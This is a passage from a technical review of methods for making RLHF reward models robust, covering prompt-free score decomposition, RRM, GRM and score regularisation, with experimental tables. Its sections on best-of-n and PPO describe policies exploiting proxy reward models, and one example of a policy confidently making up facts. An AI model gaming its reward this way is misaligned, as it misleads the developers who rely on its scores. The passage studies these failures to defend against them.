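average over prompts of σ( Δr(x) − Δr₂ ) = ½

Subtracting Δr₂ leaves a preference that favours neither response on average. If a pair has gaps of 3 and 1 under two equally likely prompts, Δr₂ is 2 and the prompt-related gaps are 1 and −1. If the gaps are 3 and −3, Δr₂ is 0 and the whole preference depends on the prompt. In the example with the extreme scores, Δr₂ is about −1, which correctly favours the second response.

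The left-hand side falls as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search can find the solution. The code starts with an interval wide enough to contain the solution, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains it. The search needs no second reward model.

But the information criterion alone doesn't determine this solution. Suppose the data contain two pairs, and the averaged probability for V is 0.8 in both. A split whose prompt-related part favours the first response with average probability 0.6 in one pair and 0.4 in the other also satisfies both conditions, and Z still has maximum entropy. Mao and colleagues prove that their solution is optimal, but not that it is the only optimal one. The additional requirement that the average be ½ for every pair separately makes their solution sensible.

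Splitting score gaps also omits any part of the score that depends only on the prompt. That part matters when developers filter a dataset covering many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used each of six reward models to select the top 30% of responses from such a dataset. Subtracting the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt made the selected responses less helpful with all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

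### Which prompts to average over

The definition weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses. If the researchers have access to the language model that generated the responses, they can calculate these weights from its token probabilities. But with long responses, the exact weights can fall almost entirely on the original prompt. If an alternative prompt makes each of 400 tokens 5% less likely, for example, its weight relative to the original is 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about one billionth. Δr₂ then equals almost the entire gap, which leaves almost nothing for the prompt-related part.

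For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among prompts sampled from the dataset. The choice of p matters a great deal. Take one reward model with a gap of 3 for the original prompt and 1 for all others, and another whose gap reverses from 3 to −3. At p = 0.5, their prompt-free gaps are 2 and 0. At p = 0.9, they are 2.84 and 2.78, so the method can hardly tell the two models apart. The paper's list of settings specific to the method names the clustering method and the weight of a moving average, but not p. (The printed formula for this estimate also omits Δr₂ from the terms for the other prompts. The pseudocode correctly subtracts it from all of them.)

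### Choosing which pairs to train on

At each training step, the code samples comparisons and computes the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected responses. It updates the reward model only on pairs whose gap is below a threshold, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Each remaining pair goes back into the pool, up to a limited number of times. To set the threshold, the code divides recent gaps into two clusters and keeps a moving average of the boundary between them.

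Suppose the reward model has started to favour long responses. Pairs with a longer chosen response tend to have large prompt-free gaps, so training skips many of them. Pairs with a shorter chosen response tend to have negative gaps, and training on them weakens the preference for length, even if the developer hasn't identified length as the problem.

Mao and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, which is still poor given that guessing gives 50%. Plots of the training pairs also showed much less separation between pairs with longer chosen responses and pairs with shorter ones.

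In a second test, they added reversed copies of comparisons, with a request in the prompt for the longest or shortest possible response. Accuracy was 52.0% with training on only the original data, 46.4% with standard training on the mixture and 51.6% with their method. The researchers explain that their method prioritised the original comparisons, which were harder to learn. So the recovery may come from training less on the reversed copies, and doesn't show that the model learned to follow requests about length.

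### Adding responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tackles the same failure by changing the data. In its causal model, a preference label can reflect both how well each response serves the prompt and an artefact, such as length, that depends only on the responses. When the two coincide in the original data, adding comparisons with responses borrowed from other prompts helps to separate them.

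For each original comparison, Liu and colleagues take the four responses from two other comparisons. They label the prompt's own chosen and rejected responses as each preferred to all four borrowed ones, which gives eight new comparisons. They also pair the borrowed responses with each other and label all six pairs as ties.

In the original data, the chosen response is longer about 60% of the time. In the eight new comparisons with a winner, the winning response is equally likely to be longer or shorter, because both responses come from the same collection. Across all nine comparisons with a winner, the longer response therefore wins only 51% of the time.

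Liu and colleagues trained a standard model on 700,000 comparisons and tested it on a random half of the new ones. They kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2, which brought the total to 2.4 million. The standard model was therefore clearly wrong on about a third of the new comparisons it saw, further evidence that it had learned to judge responses without regard to the prompt. (Their model reads both responses together and outputs a preference, instead of giving each response a score.)

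Training on the enlarged data does not necessarily remove the causal influence of artefacts on the label, although the paper claims it does. A model could first check whether a response is relevant and then use length to rank only the relevant ones. That rule fits the new comparisons perfectly and still exploits length in the original ones. In practice, the method greatly reduced the use of length. With best-of-64 sampling, the average response shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, while the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. Leaving out the ties made little difference to policies trained with DPO.

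Average RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, mainly because accuracy on difficult chat rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that another group also found the borrowed responses effective.

### How the two methods compare

Mao and colleagues object that RRM trains on artificial mismatched pairs, which can interfere with genuine preferences. Their method trains on the original human comparisons and uses other prompts only to measure the reward model. They compared the two methods using 300,000 comparisons from the collection Liu and colleagues used, and again using SHP, a smaller public dataset. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy over three runs.

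| Training data and base model | Standard | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, Llama-3-8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral-7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| SHP, Llama-3-8B | 63 | 67 | 72 |
| SHP, Mistral-7B | 55 | 58 | 64 |

The gains over standard training are 9 to 10 points, with standard deviations of 1 to 4 points between runs. InfoRM gained only 1.2 to 3.8 points on the same benchmark, though with different training data. Policies also improved with best-of-32 sampling, where the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% for the standard model, 41.1% for RRM and 44.7% for Mao and colleagues' method. With DPO, its lead over RRM was only 1.1 points, about one standard deviation.

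The results on unfamiliar responses are strong, but they don't establish that the decomposition is responsible. Mao and colleagues mention a simpler strategy, training more on pairs with a small total gap, but don't include it as a baseline. When p is close to 1, the prompt-free gap is nearly the total gap, so the two strategies select almost the same pairs and the benefit could come from concentrating on hard examples. Repeating the prompt-swapping experiment on the trained models would also help identify the cause, preferably with prompts that make the rejected response the better one.

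### Good qualities that don't depend on the prompt

Some preferences that ignore the prompt are correct. Grammatical text is better than garbled text for almost any question, and a gratuitous threat makes almost any answer worse. The decomposition puts these qualities in r₂ along with length, and Mao and colleagues describe a prompt-free gap near zero as ideal. A reward model with a gap of zero would not prefer the grammatical response on average over prompts.

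Their training method is much milder than this ideal. It postpones training on pairs with large prompt-free gaps but never subtracts r₂ from the score, partly because the researchers recognise that a simple sum may not describe every reward model. If good grammar already gives the chosen response a large lead, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is small, so skipping the pair has little effect on training. With Llama-3-8B and the larger dataset, accuracy on safety rose from 67% to 81%, so there is no sign that the method damaged judgements of harm. However, safety often depends on the prompt as well, since a refusal suits a dangerous request but not a harmless one. Comparing each response with a copy containing grammatical errors would test the objection more directly.

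RRM's labels conflict with such qualities more directly. RRM labels two borrowed responses as a tie even if one is abusive. Liu and colleagues also assume that a rejected response is still acceptable for its own prompt, which is false if it was rejected for giving dangerous instructions. The new comparisons then rank those instructions above a polite refusal borrowed from another prompt. Even so, RRM's accuracy on safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, perhaps because the original comparisons still rank the safe response higher.

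Relevance to the prompt can't replace these other qualities. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the response. The decoder alone told chosen responses from rejected ones with only about 50% accuracy, however much data it was trained on. Both responses usually address the prompt, so a reward model needs other qualities to choose between them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* asks a language model which qualities causally matter. This can separate grammar from length if the language model's judgement is sound.

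## GRM: keeping the hidden states able to generate text

The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) of Yang and colleagues is designed to keep information in the hidden states that ordinary training would overwrite, whereas InfoRM and DIR are designed to remove information from them. GRM trains the network to score responses and, at the same time, to keep predicting text, which was the backbone's original task. Yang and colleagues expect the reward model to judge unfamiliar responses better if its hidden states can still generate text.

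### How a new head distorts old features

The method rests on a finding about image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training only a new linear head on a frozen backbone with training both together. Training both was more accurate on new images like the training ones (85.1% against 82.9%), but less accurate on ten sets of images from other distributions, such as photographs when the training images were sketches (59.3% against 66.2%).

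For example, suppose the backbone turns an input with two coordinates into one feature, 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second, and the correct output is twice this feature. Every training input lies along the first coordinate, so the network learns from the data only that the input (1, 0) should give 1.2. The head is a single multiplier that starts at 0. If the backbone is frozen, training raises the multiplier to 2, so the network also gives the correct output of 1.6 for the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

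If the backbone trains too, gradient descent with small steps also raises the first coordinate's weight, from 0.6 to 1.18, so the head rises only to 1.02 before their product reaches the required 1.2. No training input involves the second coordinate, so its weight stays at 0.8, and the output for (0, 1) is 0.81, about half the correct value. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training changes the features of familiar inputs and fits the head to the changed features, so the head no longer suits unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less.

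Stopping early doesn't help in this example, since the head never gets above 1.02. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer linear networks trained with squared error. If the pretrained features are perfect, the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a positive bound throughout training. The bound is larger when the head starts further from the best one, which suggests training the head alone first and then the whole network. This two-stage method reached 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, better than training only the head or training the whole network from the start.

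They also measured how far the features moved on one dataset of animal images. Full training moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Two-stage training moved both about a twentieth as far.

To look for the same effect in reward models, Yang and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The table gives percentage accuracy for a frozen backbone, standard training and GRM, in that order. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench (here, human preferences between responses to MT-Bench questions) are the tests from other sources.

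| Training comparisons | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 / 66.1 / 69.0 | 68.8 / 65.1 / 71.9 | 67.6 / 67.7 / 69.8 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.8 / 71.5 | 68.6 / 70.3 / 78.7 | 68.2 / 69.1 / 73.0 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 72.1 / 73.2 | 66.4 / 73.4 / 79.8 | 69.5 / 71.2 / 73.4 |

With 8,000 training comparisons, standard training beat the frozen backbone on pairs from the training source but was 3.7 points worse on HHH-Alignment. Feature distortion predicts this pattern, but the table contains no other case of it. On MT-Bench the two were level, and with more data standard training won everywhere, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its having more trainable parameters. HHH-Alignment also contains only around 200 comparisons, so a gap of 3.7 points amounts to seven or eight of them. Distortion may well occur in reward models, but these results are weak evidence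 that it explains their errors.

GRM's advantage over standard training is much better supported, since it appears in all nine comparisons. However, Yang and colleagues did not test the two-stage method, which takes about as much compute as standard training, so we don't know whether GRM does better than simply training the head first.

### Two heads on one backbone

A language model has an output layer, the language-model head, that turns hidden states into probabilities for the next token. Developers normally replace it with the reward head when they build a reward model. GRM keeps both, and they share the backbone. The total loss for a comparison is

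total loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text-generation loss

By default α is 0.01, and the reward head is a small network with 1,024 hidden units. Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with the standard linear head, for which an α of 0.001 worked better.

GRM computes the text-generation loss on the same texts as the Bradley-Terry loss. This suits the diagnosis, because distortion begins when the features of the training texts change. If those features can't change much, a reward head that fits them should also fit the features of other texts.

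However, the text-generation loss constrains the hidden states indirectly. The language-model head is also trained, so it can partly adapt to changes in them. Reward heads also usually take the hidden state at the end of the response as input, while the text-generation loss depends on the earlier states, from which the model predicts each token of the response. The loss therefore restricts the shared weights more than the vector that determines the score. Kumar and colleagues measured how far hidden states moved during training for images, but Yang and colleagues do not report this for GRM.

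GRM's accuracy on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench was lower with α at 0 or 0.1 than at values in between. Setting α to 0 removes the text-generation loss but leaves the larger reward head in place, so the head by itself does not explain GRM's gains. The InfoRM papers lack an equivalent control for their accuracy tests.

### Three text-generation losses

Let π(y) be the probability that the language-model head gives to a whole response y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the original base model. With β set to 0.1, the three versions of the loss are

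SFT: −log σ( β log π(y⁺) )

DPO: −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

DPO without a reference model: −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] )

The SFT loss makes the chosen response more likely and does not depend on the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Then log π(y⁺) is −69.3 and the SFT loss is 6.93. At α = 0.01, this adds 0.069 to the total loss, a tenth of the Bradley-Terry loss when the two responses have equal scores.

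For a response this long, the sigmoid makes almost no difference and the loss is practically 0.1 times the ordinary SFT loss, −log π(y⁺), so the ordinary loss should need an α about ten times smaller. Yang and colleagues found roughly this when training on 400,000 comparisons. With an α of 0.001, the ordinary loss gave 80.2% on HHH-Alignment, against 79.8% for their version. With an α of 0.005, the ordinary loss gave only 77.6%.

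The DPO loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the base model as the starting point. The loss begins at 0.693 for every pair and falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. However, training requires keeping a second model in memory.

Leaving out the reference model avoids this overhead but makes the loss depend on response length. A longer response has a lower probability just because it has more tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a pair with a chosen response of 150 tokens and a rejected one of 100 has a loss of 3.50. With the lengths reversed, the loss is 0.03. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

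When trained on 400,000 comparisons, the three versions performed about equally well. With 40,000, the SFT version scored 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, DPO without a reference model scored 76.6%, and DPO scored 71.6%, which was only 1.3 points above standard training. Yang and colleagues therefore use the SFT version by default, and it also needs the least compute.

The ranking makes sense if the benefit comes from preserving the ability to generate text. As Yang and colleagues note in their conference slides, the DPO loss is a form of implicit reward learning, so it mainly teaches the same preferences again.

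Yang and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by computing the text-generation loss on general pretraining text from websites, papers and books, using as many samples as there were comparisons. With 400,000 comparisons, this worked as well as the default, scoring 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench. With 40,000, it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, achieving half of the default's gain over standard training. Text that contains no information about preferences can thus improve a reward model, as the feature-distortion account implies. But with limited data, some of the default's advantage seems to come from learning what good responses look like. *GRAM* also uses unlabelled data, but in a separate stage before fine-tuning a generative reward model on labelled data.

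### The derivation from an adversarial policy

Yang and colleagues also motivate the extra losses mathematically, starting from a reward model that faces a policy trying to exploit it. The reward model minimises

L(r) + γ · max over π of [ average score of π − β · KL(π ‖ base model) ]

where L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss and γ is the weight of the adversarial term. The maximum has the exact solution given earlier for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The best policy, π*, gives each response its base-model probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant Z. The value of the maximum is β times the average of log Z over prompts, with

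Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y given x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Suppose β is 1 and the base model has three possible answers to a prompt: A with probability 50%, B with 49% and a nonsensical C with 1%. The training data compare only A and B, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. If it scores C at 0, log Z is 0.62. If it mistakenly scores C at 6, log Z is 1.77, and the best policy writes C 69% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases because C is not in the data. The adversarial term therefore penalises unjustified high scores for responses outside the comparisons, which standard training does not.

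As written, however, the objective has no minimum. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but lowers the adversarial term by γ times that constant, so the total can fall without limit. Both papers that the derivation draws on prevent this with a reference point. The objective in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) subtracts the score of a response generated by a fixed baseline policy. GRM's derivation follows *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) and requires the responses of a fixed calibration policy to have an average score of zero.

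From the definition of π*, every response satisfies β log Z = r − β log(π*/π_ref). Averaging this over the calibration policy's responses makes r disappear, which leaves

β · average of log Z = −β · average of log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) )

If the calibration responses are the chosen responses in the data, minimising this quantity maximises their probability under π*, so it is an SFT loss. In the example, with A as the chosen response, raising C's score from 0 to 6 lowers A's probability under π* from 73% to 23%. The negative log of that probability rises by 1.15, the same as the increase in log Z.

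The DPO loss comes from a different step. Yang and colleagues split the Bradley-Terry loss into two terms, weighted 1 − α and α, and write the scores in the second one using π*. The second term then has the form of a DPO loss, but it still equals the Bradley-Terry loss for every pair, so it doesn't add a constraint yet.

Two steps in the argument are not proved. One is the choice of calibration policy. Using the chosen responses is sensible, but the algebra does not require it. Subtracting a constant from the scores gives any set of responses an average of zero, so the calibration condition excludes almost nothing. If the rejected responses were the calibration set, the same steps would produce a loss that makes rejected responses more likely.

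The larger gap comes when Yang and colleagues replace π* with the language-model head. π* is computed from the scores, which is why C's score of 6 raises the SFT loss. The language-model head has its own weights, so GRM's reward head could give C a score of 6 without changing the text-generation loss. This removes the penalty on unjustified high scores. The two heads now affect each other only through the backbone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they relax the relationship, which they do because computing Z would require summing over every response the base model could write.

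The guarantees in the literature GRM draws on don't apply after this replacement. Cen and colleagues prove theirs for a policy that is trained directly and implicitly defines the reward. The method in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* also produces a policy, one that performs well against an adversarially chosen reward model. GRM instead produces a reward model with no fixed mathematical relation to its language-model head.

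Yang and colleagues tried a version closer to the derivation that acts on the score itself. It drops Z and adds a loss of −log σ(r(x, y⁺)), which rewards high scores for chosen responses. With 40,000 comparisons it didn't help overall, and with 400,000 it helped only slightly. But Z penalised high scores elsewhere, and without it the reward model can lower the extra loss by adding a constant to every score, which changes no ranking. We can therefore learn little about the adversarial objective from these results, and the best justification for GRM is experimental.

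### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

With 400,000 training comparisons, GRM raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 79.8%, but only from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs from the training source. A method that specifically improves judgement of unfamiliar responses should produce this pattern. The 2.2-point gain on MT-Bench is weaker support. When Yang and colleagues trained on 8,000 comparisons, GRM gained more on same-source pairs (2.9 points) than on MT-Bench (2.1). The claim of a special benefit for unfamiliar responses therefore depends heavily on HHH-Alignment, where 6.4 points is about 13 comparisons.

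GRM trained on 40,000 comparisons also beat a standard reward model trained on 400,000 in both outside tests, by 5.3 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.8 on MT-Bench. It was 0.6 points behind on pairs from the same source as the training data.

Baselines sometimes beat versions of GRM, although Yang and colleagues write that all three versions consistently outperform them. With 400,000 comparisons, the ensemble of three standard models scored 73.7% on MT-Bench, slightly above every version of GRM. With 40,000, the ensemble beat the DPO version on HHH-Alignment, 72.2% to 71.6%. Label smoothing, which trains the model as if each label had a 10% chance of being wrong, beat the DPO version on MT-Bench, 71.9% to 71.3%. The SFT version lost only to the ensemble with 400,000 comparisons.

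Results on RewardBench were more uneven. The table gives average accuracy over the benchmark's four categories. The margin baseline trains the model to produce a wider score gap between two responses when the dataset's ratings of them are further apart.

| Method | Gemma-2B, 40,000 | Gemma-2B, 400,000 | Mistral-7B, 40,000 | Mistral-7B, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
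| Margin | 66.1 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 74.5 |
| Label smoothing | 61.1 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Ensemble | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 76.6 |
| GRM, SFT, linear head | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| GRM, SFT, default head | 66.8 | 70.8 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| GRM, DPO without reference, linear head | 61.7 | 70.2 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| GRM, DPO without reference, default head | 66.6 | 70.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 |

GRM with the SFT loss and a linear head beat every baseline in all four settings. This is the cleanest comparison between GRM and the standard model, which also has a linear head. The other versions of GRM did not always beat the baselines. On Gemma-2B with 400,000 comparisons, the ensemble beat the default GRM, and label smoothing beat both versions without a reference model. With 40,000 comparisons, one of the versions without a reference model was 2.8 points worse than standard training.

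The largest gain in average accuracy was 10.1 points, for Mistral-7B with 40,000 comparisons. About 60% of it came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. With 400,000 comparisons, reasoning accounted for about three-quarters of the 3.2-point gain, and accuracy on safety fell slightly. Reasoning accuracy also varied widely across the baselines. With Mistral-7B and 40,000 comparisons, it was 43.6% for the margin loss and 79.7% for label smoothing. Because reasoning accuracy varies so much between models trained on the same pairs, it may depend on one systematic difference between the correct and incorrect solutions.

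The tables also give no margins of error. The default GRM on Mistral-7B scored 0.8 points lower with ten times the data, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little. The printed formula for label smoothing probably contains a misprint, because the score gap has the same sign in both terms, which reduces the formula to 0.8 times the standard loss. If the code contained the same error, the label-smoothing rows would differ from the standard ones by little more than chance, and chance would then account for differences of up to 4 points.

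Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves and so already limits how much the backbone can change. Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on one of the largest open preference datasets. This GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX, a standard reward model with the same base model and training data. GRM did 5.9 points better on reasoning, 2.7 on difficult chat and 1.6 on safety, but 0.8 points worse on ordinary chat. Another group trained FsfairX, so differences in training settings could explain part of the gap.

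### Policies optimised against GRM

Yang and colleagues next ran a gold-model simulation like the one Gao and colleagues ran. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 20,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, and they trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B proxies on the labelled comparisons. Gemma-2B was the policy throughout.

The best-of-n experiments used 1,000 held-out prompts and up to 405 responses to each. Once the KL divergence passed about 4 nats, some baseline proxies stopped choosing better responses or began to choose worse ones, although the scores they gave kept rising. With GRM, the gold score rose throughout. For the Mistral-7B proxies, it reached about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the standard reward model.

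PPO exploited the proxies more severely. Policies trained against the baselines began to lose gold score early in training, while policies trained against GRM kept improving. These runs had no KL penalty, according to the paper's list of settings. Omitting the penalty isolates the effect of the reward model, but developers normally use one, and it might remove part of GRM's advantage.

The researchers repeated both tests after flipping 25% of the labels. Most baselines overoptimised more severely, while GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly afterwards. As with InfoRM, this shows resistance only to random errors, not to systematic ones.

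The results for label smoothing show why accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model. With Mistral-7B and 40,000 comparisons, label smoothing raised the RewardBench average by 3.9 points over standard training. But in the simulation, best-of-n and PPO quickly exploited the Mistral-7B proxy trained with label smoothing, and its gold scores were worse than those of the other baselines.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the final PPO policies on 100 test prompts. With the Gemma-2B reward models, the policy trained against GRM won 68% of comparisons with the one trained against the standard model and lost 27%. With Mistral-7B it won 73% and lost 21%. Margins this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 prompts.

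In their selected examples, the policies trained against ensembles sometimes repeated a few words endlessly. One prompt asked how long a chef needs to cook the remaining potatoes when 7 of 9 are done and each takes 3 minutes. The policy trained against the standard model multiplied 7 by 3, while the GRM policy correctly answered 6 minutes. Another prompt asked which lead singer of the Eagles had created Mission Records. The GRM policy named Don Henley and added that the label had signed Fleetwood Mac and Bon Jovi, which made their careers with other companies. Yang and colleagues present this answer as a success because it is concise. This is only one example, but the policy evidently hadn't learned to avoid confidently making things up.

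### How independent the tests are

The gold model is a weak substitute for human judges in this simulation. Ray2333, the account that publishes the GRM models, describes it on the Hugging Face page *reward model Mistral 7B instruct Unified Feedback* as Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on Unified-Feedback. The proxies' prompts and responses come from the same dataset, and the larger proxies start from the same base model. The gold model agrees with the labels on 77.4% of test pairs, so a proxy that copied it perfectly would still contradict more than a fifth of the original preferences.

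Every proxy in the comparison shares this overlap, so it does not obviously favour GRM. It does make a high gold score less meaningful, because the simulation counts any mistake that the gold and proxy models share as an improvement. GPT-4o's verdicts are therefore important as the only outside check on the policies, and they agree with the gold scores.

The accuracy tests are also closer to the training data than the term "out-of-distribution" suggests. Unified-Feedback includes Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and HHH-Alignment also comes from Anthropic. Unified-Feedback also includes conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, whose researchers created MT-Bench. The prompts and responses differ, but the standards for a good response are probably similar. GRM's results show that it transfers preferences better to similar datasets, but not how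 well it would judge responses from a much stronger policy or agree with annotators who have different standards.

Yang and colleagues list two limitations of their work. They used synthetic label noise because human labels were too expensive, and they lacked the resources to test models with more than 10 billion parameters.

### Later GRM models

Ray2333 later released models that provide evidence missing from the paper, and the most informative one tests GRM's hidden states directly. Ray2333 froze the backbone of the 8-billion-parameter GRM and replaced its reward head with a new linear one trained on the same dataset. This model scored 86.1% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the complete GRM and 84.7% for FsfairX, so it kept about 60% of GRM's gain over FsfairX. This supports the claim that GRM improves the representation, although it rests on a single run and does not show that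 less distortion is the reason.

GRM's advantage over standard training was smaller in a later comparison on Gemma-2B. Ray2333's page for *Gemma 2B rewardmodel baseline* reports 73.7% for a standard reward model and 75.3% for GRM. The page for *GRM Gemma 2B sftreg* confirms that both models used the same mixture of preference data. The gain was 1.6 points, while the paper reports gains for the linear version of 5.0 points with 40,000 comparisons and 3.3 with 400,000.

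Better data made a much larger difference. Skywork, a developer of open reward models, selected about 80,000 comparisons from public datasets. Ray2333 reports that further training on this data raised the Gemma-2B GRM from 75.3% to 84.7% (*GRM Gemma 2B rewardmodel ft*) and the Llama-3 GRM from 87.0% to 91.5% (*GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft*).

Contamination could explain part of such a gain. Skywork found that 4,957 pairs in the first version of its dataset overlapped heavily with RewardBench prompts, and removed them from the second. The pages for these two GRM models don't specify which version was used. But the overlap may not have mattered much, because Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.5% with the first version and 93.1% with the second.

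That Skywork model is also the best available test of whether GRM still helps when the data are good. It is a Llama-3.1 model that Skywork trained on the cleaned comparisons without changing the algorithm or architecture. Ray2333 lists the same cleaned dataset for *GRM_Llama3.1_8B_rewardmodel-ft*, a GRM model of the same size and family, which scored 92.6%, half a point lower. This fits the trend in the other results, where GRM's advantage over standard training was largest with few comparisons and shrank as the data improved. It doesn't show that GRM is harmful, because the two teams may have used different settings and scores above 90% leave little room for improvement.

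## Limiting the size of hidden states and the spread of rewards

GRM constrains the hidden states indirectly, by training the model to keep generating text. A more direct approach is to limit how large the scores become, or how far apart the hidden states move. Extreme scores matter because optimisation favours the responses that get them, whether or not they are good.

### How training inflates scores

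With a linear head, the score is the dot product of a weight vector w and the hidden state h, sometimes plus a constant:

r(x, y) = w · h = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

Here ‖h‖ is the norm (length) of the hidden state and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. At a fixed angle, doubling the hidden state's length doubles the score. The score gap between two responses is w · (h⁺ − h⁻), so it can grow when their hidden states move apart.

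The Bradley-Terry loss rewards a wider gap even on pairs already in the right order.

| Gap | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Doubling every score would turn a gap of 3 into a gap of 6 and remove 95% of the remaining loss. But the ranking would not change, so the model would have learned nothing new about which response is better, and its mistaken gaps on unfamiliar responses would double too.

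*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses a linear head that can rank every training pair correctly. Gradient descent brings the loss towards zero, but the weight vector converges only in direction. Its norm grows without limit because no finite reward gap gives zero loss, although the growth slows as the gradient shrinks.

### What happens to the hidden states

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes overoptimisation mainly to the dispersion of hidden-state norms, meaning how much ‖h‖ varies between responses. The researchers trained reward models from four Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The norm of the weight vector stayed near 1, so the wider reward gaps had to come from the hidden states. In the two 3-billion-parameter models, the distance between the hidden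 states of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout training, and so did its spread, with a long tail of very distant pairs.

However, the distance between hidden states can grow without their norms becoming more dispersed. Two vectors of norm 10 are 0 apart if they point the same way and 14.1 apart if they are at right angles. The norms that Hong and colleagues plot vary little, from about 91 to 93 for Llama-3.2-3B and from about 174 to 186 for Qwen2.5-3B, probably because Llama and Qwen models rescale the last hidden state with a normalisation layer. For the same direction, a norm of 93 gives a score only 2% larger than a norm of 91. Large differences in score must therefore come mostly from the direction of the hidden state, and the paper's evidence supports growing distance as a cause better than dispersion of norms.

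### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

The remedy that Hong and colleagues propose is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which penalises the average score in each training batch:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (sum of all scores in the batch / number of scores)²

In most of the experiments, λ is 0.001. For example, a batch might contain two pairs, with scores of 8 (chosen) and 2 (rejected) in the first and −1 and −5 in the second. The four scores average 1, so the penalty is 1² = 1, which adds 0.001 to the loss. Before multiplication by λ, the gradient is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 for every score. The penalty therefore pushes all four scores down equally, and the gaps stay at 6 and 4. Scores of 1,000 and −1,000 in each pair would have no penalty, because they average 0.

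Hong and colleagues describe a different effect. Their gradient is proportional to each response's own score, so it would push the 8 down hard and the −5 up. This is the gradient of the average squared score, whereas their formula penalises the squared average. Only the first penalty directly limits extreme scores, so anyone reproducing the method should check which one the released code uses.

The table compares both with a third penalty, on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. All three rows have gaps of 6 and 4, so they have the same Bradley-Terry loss.

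| Scores in the two pairs | Squared batch average | Average squared pair sum | Average squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 and −1, −5 | 1 | 68 | 23.5 |
| 7, 1 and −2, −6 | 0 | 64 | 22.5 |
| 3, −3 and 2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |

Once each pair is centred on zero, the average squared score is the only penalty that stays above zero, because it equals a quarter of the squared gap between the pair's two scores. If a model could set each gap freely, this penalty would stop the gap from growing beyond about 5.8 at λ = 0.001 and 3.9 at λ = 0.01, while the other two penalties would not limit it.

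### Unseen prompts and unseen response writers

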